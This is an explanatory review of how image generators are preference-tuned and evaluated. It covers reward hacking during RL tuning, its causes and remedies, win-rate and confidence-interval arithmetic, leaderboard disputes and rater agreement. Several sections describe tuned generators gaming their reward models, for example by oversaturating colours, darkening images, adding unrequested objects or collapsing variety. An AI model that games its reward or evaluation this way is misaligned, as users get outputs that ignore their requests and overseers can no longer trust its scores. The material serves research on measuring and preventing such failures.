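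Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, a small unified model, with different rewards and tracked eight automatic scores. When the reward was HPS, a model of human preference, colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and the generator got worse at drawing the right objects. When the reward was an object detector, scenes became simple and centred on the objects, and aesthetic scores fell. Every reward also led to deformities, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

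The reward models did little to discourage the deformities. On 202 pairs of one normal and one deformed image, HPS scored the normal image higher only 53% of the time, and the best existing reward model, ImageReward, did so 68% of the time (with ties counted as half). Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to write better instructions for a small model judge, which reached 80%. Tuning on HPS alone raised realism on a benchmark called WISE from 0.36 to 0.45 and improved the other WISE scores, so by that measure the tuned generator was better overall than the untuned one despite the new deformities. Adding the judge to the HPS reward raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

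A reward model's bias can help if the generator has the opposite bias. Yuan and colleagues found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid pictures, while PickScore does the opposite. PickScore worked well for tuning BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid, and HPSv2 worked well for FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plainer. Combining several reward models reduced the biases but didn't eliminate hacking, and the team had to calibrate the models against one another to reduce it further.

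### How a difference of 0.001 becomes a large update

One cause of hacking lies in the arithmetic of GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are two groups of four images:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.801, 0.802, 0.803, 0.804 | 0.8025 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

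The score gaps in the first group are 200 times as large as those in the second, yet the advantages are identical. The highest-scoring image in the first group is probably better than the lowest-scoring one, whereas the order in the second may depend on a few pixels of background. Training still favours the image that scored 0.804 just as strongly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage".

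Purely random errors would mostly cancel out over many groups of images and would mainly slow training. A small consistent bias is more dangerous. If a reward model adds 0.003 to the score of any darker picture, this hardly matters in a group whose scores are far apart, but in a group whose scores differ by only about 0.003, it can move the worst image level with the best. When a generator's pictures are all about equally good, as they often are late in training, the bias may be the only consistent signal left.

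*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, supports the arithmetic with a proof. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

The obvious fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but this can cause other problems. In an experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a small language model that calls software tools used the correct format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO and never after GRPO without the division. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the division within each group and raises the difference between each image's score and the group mean to a power above 1, keeping its sign. If the power is 2, the best image in the first group above counts 40,000 times as much as the best in the second. The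 method then divides by the spread across the whole batch to keep the updates manageable.

FLUX.1 [dev] was tuned with the same rewards using the new rule and using DanceGRPO, which follows the ordinary rule. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether a generator draws the right objects, was 0.67 with the new rule and 0.54 with DanceGRPO. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much smaller model, scored 0.53 with the new rule and 0.51 with DanceGRPO.

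### Pref-GRPO and the darkening pictures

Wang and colleagues observed reward hacking when they tuned FLUX.1 [dev] with Flow-GRPO. The score rose steadily with UnifiedReward as the reward, but the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the score also kept rising, but the pictures collapsed into heavy oversaturation around step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered within each group, so its earlier collapse fits the normalisation explanation.

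Someone had to look at the images to find the problem, because automatic scores didn't reveal it. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, none of which the team had used as rewards in these runs, all scored both tuned generators higher on average than the untuned one.

Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with a win rate. A model judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If a group of four images has a clear ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The method then normalises these win rates in the usual way.

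| How the team tuned FLUX.1 [dev] | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether pictures follow the details of 600 prompts. Pref-GRPO did best on both benchmarks, and its pictures kept FLUX's original look. The third row is a control because it uses the same reward model as the second. Converting the scores to win rates alone greatly reduced the darkening but added less than a point on each benchmark. Most of the improvement in following prompts came from the pairwise judge.

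However, the team's explanation for the reduced darkening is incomplete. If we convert 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 to win rates and normalise them, the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training still exaggerates the small differences between the images. Win rates may help by limiting the effect of outliers, such as an image that gets an unusually high score by exploiting a quirk in the scoring. If the top score were 0.850 instead of 0.804, ordinary GRPO would give that image an advantage of 1.73, while win rates would still give it 1.34.

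Pairwise judging takes longer because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight images, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of sixteen. When the team reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. A consistent bias, such as a preference for darker pictures, would be a harder test than random errors.

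### Arena's remedy: content checks and vetoes

Ban and colleagues trained their preference reward model on about five million human votes from Arena, far more than anyone tuning on a public dataset had. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with one added layer that outputs a score. They removed careless voters and poor prompts, and randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images to make the scores depend less on those properties.

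They then tuned FLUX.2 [dev] with DiffusionNFT and had two model judges compare its outputs with those of the untuned generator on 1,000 Arena prompts. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Requested content alone | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus a check for unrequested content | 64.2 | 56.1 |
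| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Training on five million votes alone thus produced a generator no better than the one Ban and colleagues started with. With PickScore as the only reward, the generator won 46.1% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 51.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. When Gemini judged faithfulness to the prompt separately, the win rate was below 50% for both reward models and kept falling during training. With the Arena reward model, aesthetics held up, so the generator was sacrificing requested content for looks.

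This result also shows that dividing by each group's standard deviation can't be the only cause of hacking. Ban and colleagues divide by the spread across the whole batch instead, which gives groups of nearly equal images little weight, and the generator still got worse.

A smaller model judge checks each picture for the requested content by answering yes-or-no questions about the prompt, about 18 per prompt on average. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. One question can depend on another, so if the picture has no mandala, "Is the mandala symmetrical?" automatically counts as a no.

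This check led to a new form of reward hacking, in which the generator added objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the tuned generator also put a solid toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unrequested content, such as whether a background is really plain. They used these questions only for the roughly 3,100 of 10,000 training prompts that a language model had classed as strict. When they used them for every prompt, the win rate under Gemini was 60.5% instead of 64.2%, because the generator also removed harmless background detail.

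They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. A detector for each fault can veto the preference reward. If a picture contains gibberish, a preference reward of +1.2 becomes 0, while one of −0.5 stays the same. A picture earns nothing for passing, so the generator can't raise its reward by learning to satisfy the detectors. When the team gave points for passing instead, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

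The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator did well on. The version without vetoes clearly lost to the untuned generator on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two versions' weights could therefore help. The averaged version had a win rate of 66.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.5% to 68.3%, which overlaps with the interval for the version without vetoes.

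Live voters on Arena confirmed most of the gain. The averaged version gained 69 points there, and the version with both content checks but no vetoes had already gained 57. The 12-point difference is within the averaged version's 13-point margin of error. But voters never saw the version tuned on preference alone. The evidence that it was no better than the untuned generator comes entirely from model judges, whose instructions list faithfulness to the prompt as the first criterion. Arena's voters seem to care less about missing objects, so they might have liked it more than the judges did.

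The number of votes still mattered with the content checks in place, since the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 pairs and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. PickScore reached 58.1% in the same set-up, compared with 61.1% for an Arena model trained on 500,000 pairs. PickScore was trained on slightly more pairs than that, so newer images or a larger backbone probably also helped the Arena model.

All these figures come from one random seed per configuration and only two base models. On the second, Ideogram-4, every run also included a reward for rendering text correctly. The tuned generator won 26.6% of comparisons under Gemini without the content checks and 55.3% with both of them. The win rates are also somewhat too high, because the team tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which were not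 used to choose the checkpoints, the averaged version won 60.1% and the version trained on preference alone won 52.7%. Ban and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller because these prompts are simpler, but part of the difference may be that the checkpoints weren't selected for their results on them.

### Loss of variety and the "AI look"

In each comparison on a site like Arena, a voter sees one picture from each generator. A generator that gives every woman the same face could win all its comparisons, because people would notice the repetition only if they looked at many of its pictures together.

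Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, treat this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking. They wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of face, art style, layout or lighting, and measured how much the pictures differed. They tuned FLUX.1 [dev] on HPSv2.1, with these results:

| | HPSv2.1 score | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of lighting and colour |
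|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO raised the preference score the most but lost three-quarters of the range of styles. Since most of the prompts asked for different things, this loss is also a failure to follow instructions. When prompts asked for dim lighting or black and white, the tuned generators often produced their usual look. Twenty people compared sets of pictures from five generators, and they chose the untuned generator as best for variety of lighting and colour 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time.

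The team's remedy, D²-Align, builds on their observation that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. The method learns a correction to the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt, rather than relying on hand-picked words, then tunes the generator on the corrected score. In a separate test with 100 ordinary prompts, people picked D²-Align's picture as the best of five 48.2% of the time, so the extra variety didn't make its pictures less appealing. D²-Align tuned the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Steps of different methods aren't equivalent, but the shorter training may have preserved some of the variety. The correction probably contributes too, because it also helped when the team added it to DanceGRPO.

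Users call the uniform style of many generated pictures the "AI look". It includes oversaturated textures, and *RealGen* (2025) also reports oily-looking faces, even in strong models such as GPT-Image-1. The experiments above make preference tuning a plausible cause, but commercial generators also differ in their training data and supervised fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the look comes from preference tuning.

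One explanation is that developers average conflicting tastes. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes an argument from Krea, a company that makes image generators, that if one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator tuned on both sets of votes may satisfy neither. The gains with Arena's voters show that a pooled reward can still please people on average, but not whether users with unusual tastes benefited.

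Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these models measure general taste, as developers trained them to, and that the mistake is letting this taste override an explicit request. They asked for deliberately unattractive pictures and scored the results with HPSv3. For one prompt that called for poor lighting and noise, a conventionally good picture that ignored the request scored 11.56, while a picture that followed it scored 0.17. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas attractive generated images typically score 10 to 15. On this view, the problem goes beyond technical error, and a more accurate model of the average voter wouldn't help.

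Some developers have responded to reward hacking by changing the reward. *RealGen* replaces human preferences with a reward for images that AI-image detectors fail to flag. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses an adversarial reward based on a general vision model, and reports a 70% win rate for image quality over Flow-GRPO tuned on PickScore. A win rate doesn't measure variety, so its images may be better without being more varied.

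Others keep preference tuning but aim for a more definite taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents an "opinionated" model as an answer to oversaturated textures, and reports that it matches the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. An opinionated model could still replace one uniform look with another. For its later Krea 2 models, Krea aims for a wide range of styles that users can steer, because a "single polished default" is of little use to someone still exploring ideas. Their training still includes a preference stage, after pretraining and fine-tuning on data the company selected to cover many styles.

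## Baselines and win rates

A baseline is the system whose outputs raters see beside the tested model's, and it determines what the test can show. When Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea [dev] matches FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, FLUX1.1 [pro] is the baseline. A reference model is the frozen copy that tuning holds a generator close to, so it influences what the generator learns. The two are often the same network, since a developer may penalise drift from the untuned generator and later ask people to compare the tuned generator with it.

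### Five kinds of baseline

| Baseline | What a win can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before tuning | Tuning made people like the outputs more | Whether either version is any good |
| An earlier release | People like the new product more | Which of the changes helped |
| A rival system | People like this product more than the rival's | Why |
| A text model joined to an image generator | One model can do better than these two together | Whether it would beat better components |
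| Human-made work | The model matches or beats these people at this task | Whether better human work exists |

The untuned model is the best baseline for testing tuning, because everything else can stay the same. Ban and colleagues could reasonably credit their tuning for FLUX.2 [dev]'s 69-point gain with Arena's voters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a similar gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5, but companies may change the data, the architecture and the tuning between releases. Comparing releases therefore shows customers which version voters prefer but gives researchers little evidence about the cause.

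*Wan-Weaver* (2026) presents a model for interleaved responses. On a benchmark of over 2,000 samples, the model beat two pipelines, GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 and Gemini with Flux, but came slightly behind Google's Nano Banana overall. The win over the first pipeline is weak evidence for using a single model instead of a pipeline, because DALL·E 3 dates from 2023 and was 82nd of 88 models in Arena's art category by 29 November 2026. The loss to Nano Banana is also hard to interpret, since the paper suggests that Nano Banana's consistency from step to step may come partly from repeating nearly the same picture.

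In IntReal, Yu and colleagues used human-made work both as a competitor to models and as a reference for scoring them. A model can beat the human work on text richness, but subject consistency measures similarity to the real image, so a picture that improves on the original could score lower. Only text richness could support a claim that a model writes as informatively as people, and the meaning of that claim would depend on whether those people were, for example, nurses or bloggers writing in a hurry.

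### How a comparison becomes unfair

A developer's system might pass the request for a burn guide through a language model, which adds "friendly drawings, large labels, one step per page", while the baseline gets only the user's original words. If the developer's system wins, the added instructions may be the reason. The comparison is fair if the claim is about finished products as people use them, but both systems should get the same prompt if the claim is about the generators.

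Resolution can have a similar effect, since a picture may win just for being sharper. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks image generators, specifies images of 1024 by 1024 pixels in its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* and shrinks the output of any model that can't generate images that small. Arena instead lists a 2K version of Seedream 4.0 as a separate entry.

Picking the best of several samples can give a generator a large lead over an equally good baseline. If a developer makes four pictures, chooses the one raters would like most and compares it with a single picture from the same generator, the chosen picture should win 80% of the time, because each of the five pictures is equally likely to be the best and four of them are the developer's. Artificial Analysis prevents this by generating one image per prompt with a fixed random seed.

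Raters who know which company made a picture may favour it, so most tests hide the names. This only partly conceals the source, because generators have recognisable styles. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, used software to trace pictures from 22 generators to the right one with about 91% accuracy, where guessing would give under 5%. Someone who wanted to promote a particular model could often use this method to find out which picture to vote for, though the result doesn't show that ordinary voters recognise the models.

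Finally, a developer can get a high win rate by choosing a weak baseline or keeping an old one for too long. When Artificial Analysis launched its public image arena in 2024, it described DALL·E 2 as the clear leader of the previous year. Voters were already choosing it less than 25% of the time, so a new generator that beat it in three-quarters of comparisons would have been about average for the arena.

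### Three win rates from the same votes

A win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, and it depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose 200 people compare two guides to treating burns. The new model's guide gets 90 votes, the baseline's gets 70, and 40 people call it a tie. The new model's win rate is 45% if ties stay in the total and about 56% if they are excluded.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Win rate |
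|---|---|---|
| A tie is half a win | (90 + 20) / 200 | 55% |
| Leave ties out | 90 / 160 | 56% |
| A tie is not a win | 90 / 200 | 45% |

Under the last rule, the new model seems to have lost, although it won 20 more votes than the baseline. This distortion grows with the number of ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that roughly 30–40% of votes in three collections of chatbot comparisons were ties. If 40% of votes were ties and ties didn't count as wins, two equally good models would each have a win rate of 30%.

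The meaning of a draw is also unclear. Arena's system has treated a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their scores together. But Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the scores made predictions of later votes 1–3% more accurate in relative terms. Draws were about 35% more likely on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones. The closeness of the two models' scores made almost no difference. So a draw may reflect an easy prompt more than two equal models, at least for chatbots.

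### Margins of error

For n independent votes without ties, the usual 95% confidence interval around a win rate p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If a model wins 110 of 200 comparisons, its win rate is 55% with a margin of error of 6.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 62%. Since the interval includes 50%, people may have no overall preference. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 385 votes. Even then, if the true win rate is 55%, the interval will exclude 50% only about half the time. Detecting that lead 80% of the time takes about 780 votes.

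Votes on the same prompt aren't independent, because one badly drawn tap can lose ten votes at once. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. Suppose our 200 votes consist of ten votes on each of 20 prompts, with a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, so the votes are worth only about 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 43% to 67%. Collecting 100 votes per prompt instead of ten would give 2,000 votes, but they would be worth only about 96 independent ones. More prompts help far more than more voters.

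If researchers don't know the correlation, they can resample whole prompts. They draw 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate the win rate using all the votes on each prompt drawn. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026) presents a software package for comparing language models that uses this method to handle the clustering problem quantified in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Ignoring this problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would mean that the correct intervals are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent and acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too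 narrow.

### From Elo points to win rates

Leaderboards usually report scores instead of win rates. On an Elo scale, the expected win rate of a model that leads another by d points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For the 69-point gap between the tuned and untuned FLUX.2 [dev], the formula gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.672), or about 60%. The two scores had margins of error of 13 and 14 points. If the errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 50 to 88 points, which means a win rate between 57% and 62%. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led Arena's art category by 4 points in late November 2026, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.6%.

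These win rates are predictions for an average prompt and voter, based on each model's results against many opponents. They depend on the Bradley–Terry assumptions, so the win rate when two models are compared directly may be higher or lower than predicted.

### Why winning doesn't show that an output is acceptable

Artificial Analysis fixes its scale by giving FLUX.2 [dev] a score of 1000, so that score doesn't show whether the generator's pictures are acceptable. Suppose people find a burn guide acceptable if its score is above some threshold. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so lowering every score by 5 wouldn't change the probability of any vote, but it could move some guides from above the threshold to below it. The same votes are therefore compatible with every guide being acceptable and with none being acceptable. More votes of the same kind would only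 measure the differences more precisely, so they couldn't show whether any guide is acceptable.

A model can win most comparisons even though many of its outputs are unacceptable. This came close to happening in the photo-editing study by Agrawal and colleagues, where GPT Image 1.5 did well in side-by-side comparisons but very few of its edits met the standard for success.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose adding the missing zero by letting raters reject every option. A response's score is then the logarithm of the share of people who choose it divided by the share who reject everything. Here are two made-up groups of burn guides:

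| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good guides | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Two bad guides | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |

In both groups, people who choose a guide prefer A by two to one, so a test without the option to reject would give A a 67% win rate each time. With that option, the good guides get positive scores and the bad ones get negative scores. A score of zero means that half of people would accept the guide if it were the only one offered.

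In an experiment on film-review text, Rho and Lee used this kind of score to withhold responses that fell short, and so let through 70% fewer unacceptable ones. They also point out that the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let annotators mark both responses as invalid, but its developers left those examples out of training. The remedy still depends on what the raters know, since someone who thinks ice is good for burns won't reject a guide that recommends it.

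A baseline of known quality can partly replace the option to reject. If a nurse has approved the baseline's guide, and other nurses think the new guide gives better treatment advice, the new advice is probably acceptable too. If parents prefer the new guide's pictures, that doesn't show its advice is acceptable. A model that wins 70% of comparisons against an approved guide still loses 30%, and some of those losing guides may contain advice that would hurt someone.

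The main defense of win rates is that comparisons are easier and steadier than absolute ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a rater who can't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. This is a good reason to use comparisons to rank models, especially when the differences are small. But even a very precise measurement of the difference between two guides doesn't show whether a parent should use either. An absolute rating can also be a yes-or-no answer to whether a guide is safe to follow. This avoids most of the difficulty of choosing between 7.3 and 8.1, although people may still draw the line in different places.

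### Public leaderboards for images

Arena and Artificial Analysis both rank image generators by blind votes between pairs of pictures, but they differ in who votes and on what.

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visits | Evaluators the company has screened |
| Prompts | Whatever visitors type | A curated set, refreshed every month |
| Mix of subjects | Follows visitors' interests | Even across use cases and capabilities |
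| Scores | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, with FLUX.2 [dev] fixed at 1000 |

According to Arena's *FAQ*, voters learn the models' names only after voting, and votes cast with the names visible don't count. Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on which confidence intervals overlap. On 19 January 2026, for example, the top two models on the image leaderboard had 1238 and 1231 points, and the leader's true rank could have been first or second.

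*Music Arena* (2025) applies the same idea to generated music. It argues that public voting judges every model by the same procedure and pool of voters, costs little because voters get something they want in return, and collects requests that are closer to real use than a researcher's list.

Arena visitors' requests aren't a balanced sample of what people need from image generators. When Arena analysed over four million prompts, about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. About 15% were unusable, including requests for a CV or a video. Removing the unusable prompts raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, since votes on such prompts are close to random. The mix of subjects also affects the ranking. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits.

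Artificial Analysis also began with public votes, over 45,000 by its launch in 2024, and asked which image best reflected the prompt. Its evaluators now choose the image they prefer. They see short hints about what the prompt is testing and must spend a minimum time on each image before voting. This should make votes more careful, but the hints also influence what evaluators count as better.

The company retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This is sensible for ranking, since such prompts don't help separate the models. But win rates can't distinguish a prompt that every model handles terribly from one that every model handles perfectly, so the leaderboard may lose prompts that expose a failure common to all the models.

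### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The best-known criticism of public voting concerns Arena's chatbot leaderboard, but Arena also runs an image leaderboard and lets companies test unreleased models under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could publish only their best result. Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others. The highest daily share of votes for a single model was 34% for Google and OpenAI but 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Companies whose models appear more often also get more data about what voters ask and like.

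To test whether private testing raises scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Their simulations suggest much larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. Its summary of the findings gives about 100 points for testing 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points for testing 20.

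Arena replied that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test as many versions as Arena has room for, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

Arena is right that 17 points is within the noise, but picking the best of several scores favors scores that are high by chance. If ten identical copies each have a margin of error of 20 points, the luckiest should score about 16 points too high. Fresh votes correct this if there are enough of them. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, soon adopted a policy that keeps a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. The policy applies only if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel, so a company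 that tests exactly ten avoids the label.

New votes don't correct for versions that differ in ways voters like. Arena regards this as a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best model. That is fair if "best" means what Arena's visitors prefer, but the version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted wasn't the one available to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the public version. Willison objected that Arena's first responses to *The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't address the main complaint, that companies could test dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

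Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. This shows that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style prompts, though the same training brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change.

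Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to companies that build models. Arena has since published its ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and in its 2025 policy it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, which would let outsiders check the calculation. Checking which versions a company tested and dropped is harder, because private versions don't appear on the leaderboard.

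### What one picture from each model can't show

Leaderboards that show one picture per model can't detect a lack of variety, however many votes they collect. For example, a generator could draw every burn on a pale hand, even though burns can look quite different on dark skin.

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had raters compare sets of pictures instead. They first tested the question on sets for which they had chosen the right answer in advance. For instance, apples in different colours should count as more diverse in colour than various fruits that are all red. The table shows how often raters gave the intended answer.

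| Question | Sets of 4 | Sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | – | 77.9% |

The question in the first row was vague, so the low scores don't show that people are bad at seeing variety. A rater could reasonably judge the mixed fruits more diverse than the apples. With eight pictures per set, naming the attribute wasn't enough, but raters did much better when they first counted, for example, the colours.

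Albuquerque and colleagues compared five generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as the colour of apples or the material of coffee cups. Each generator made 20 pictures per concept, which the team combined at random into ten sets of eight. Five raters judged each pair of sets. The team merged all the judgements on a concept into one result, to avoid treating them as independent evidence, and then tested whether either generator won on significantly more concepts than the other.

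No other generator was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. DALL·E 3 beat only Imagen 2.5, and neither Imagen 2.5 nor Muse 2.2 beat any other generator. The result covers only the attributes the team named, so a developer worried that a generator produces mostly pale hands would have to ask raters about skin tone.

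## Agreement between raters

Albuquerque and colleagues checked how much their raters agreed before merging the raters' answers into one result. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different people give the same answer about the same output. When it is low, one person's answer is a poor predictor of another's, and researchers need to find out why.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can look impressive just because one answer is very common. Suppose two parents each decide whether 100 burn guides are acceptable:

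| | Second parent accepts | Second parent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First parent accepts | 83 | 7 |
| First parent rejects | 7 | 3 |

The parents agree on 86 guides, so their raw agreement is 86%. But each of them accepts 90 guides out of 100. If they had picked those 90 at random, they would both accept a guide 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

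kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, at least one parent rejected each of 17 guides, but both parents rejected only three of them. For anyone who wants raters to catch dangerous guides, the kappa of 0.22 is a fairer summary than the 86% raw agreement.

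As Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains, Cohen's kappa fits exactly two raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, provided that every item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings, and it can treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

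For example, two raters score three guides from 1 to 5. They give the first guide 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4. One version of alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference between scores. The average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, between scores for the same guide, and 4 across all 15 possible pairs of the six scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83, even though the raters gave the same score to only one of the three guides.

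*RealityBench* (2026) reports both raw agreement and alpha for people who judged whether images were acceptable records of physical work. On two of its tasks, raw agreement was 90% and 78%, but alpha was almost the same (0.58 and 0.56).

Papers often call a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial". Caban points out that these labels come from behavioural science and have no special authority for AI evaluation, and proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for decisions about releasing a system. Those thresholds are also conventions, but they depend on what the ratings are for.

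### Otani and colleagues' survey and experiments

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers, mostly from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Twenty included a human evaluation. Only four of those gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported agreement between raters.

The team then tested whether better wording would help. Three online workers rated each of 200 images from 1 to 5. Half the images were real photographs, and half came from Stable Diffusion.

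| What raters judged | Alpha with typical wording | Alpha with more specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Realism | 0.18 | 0.39 |

For match with the prompt, the specific version described each level of the scale more precisely. The realism result is harder to interpret because the question changed from asking about general quality to asking whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and the second question may be easier to answer.

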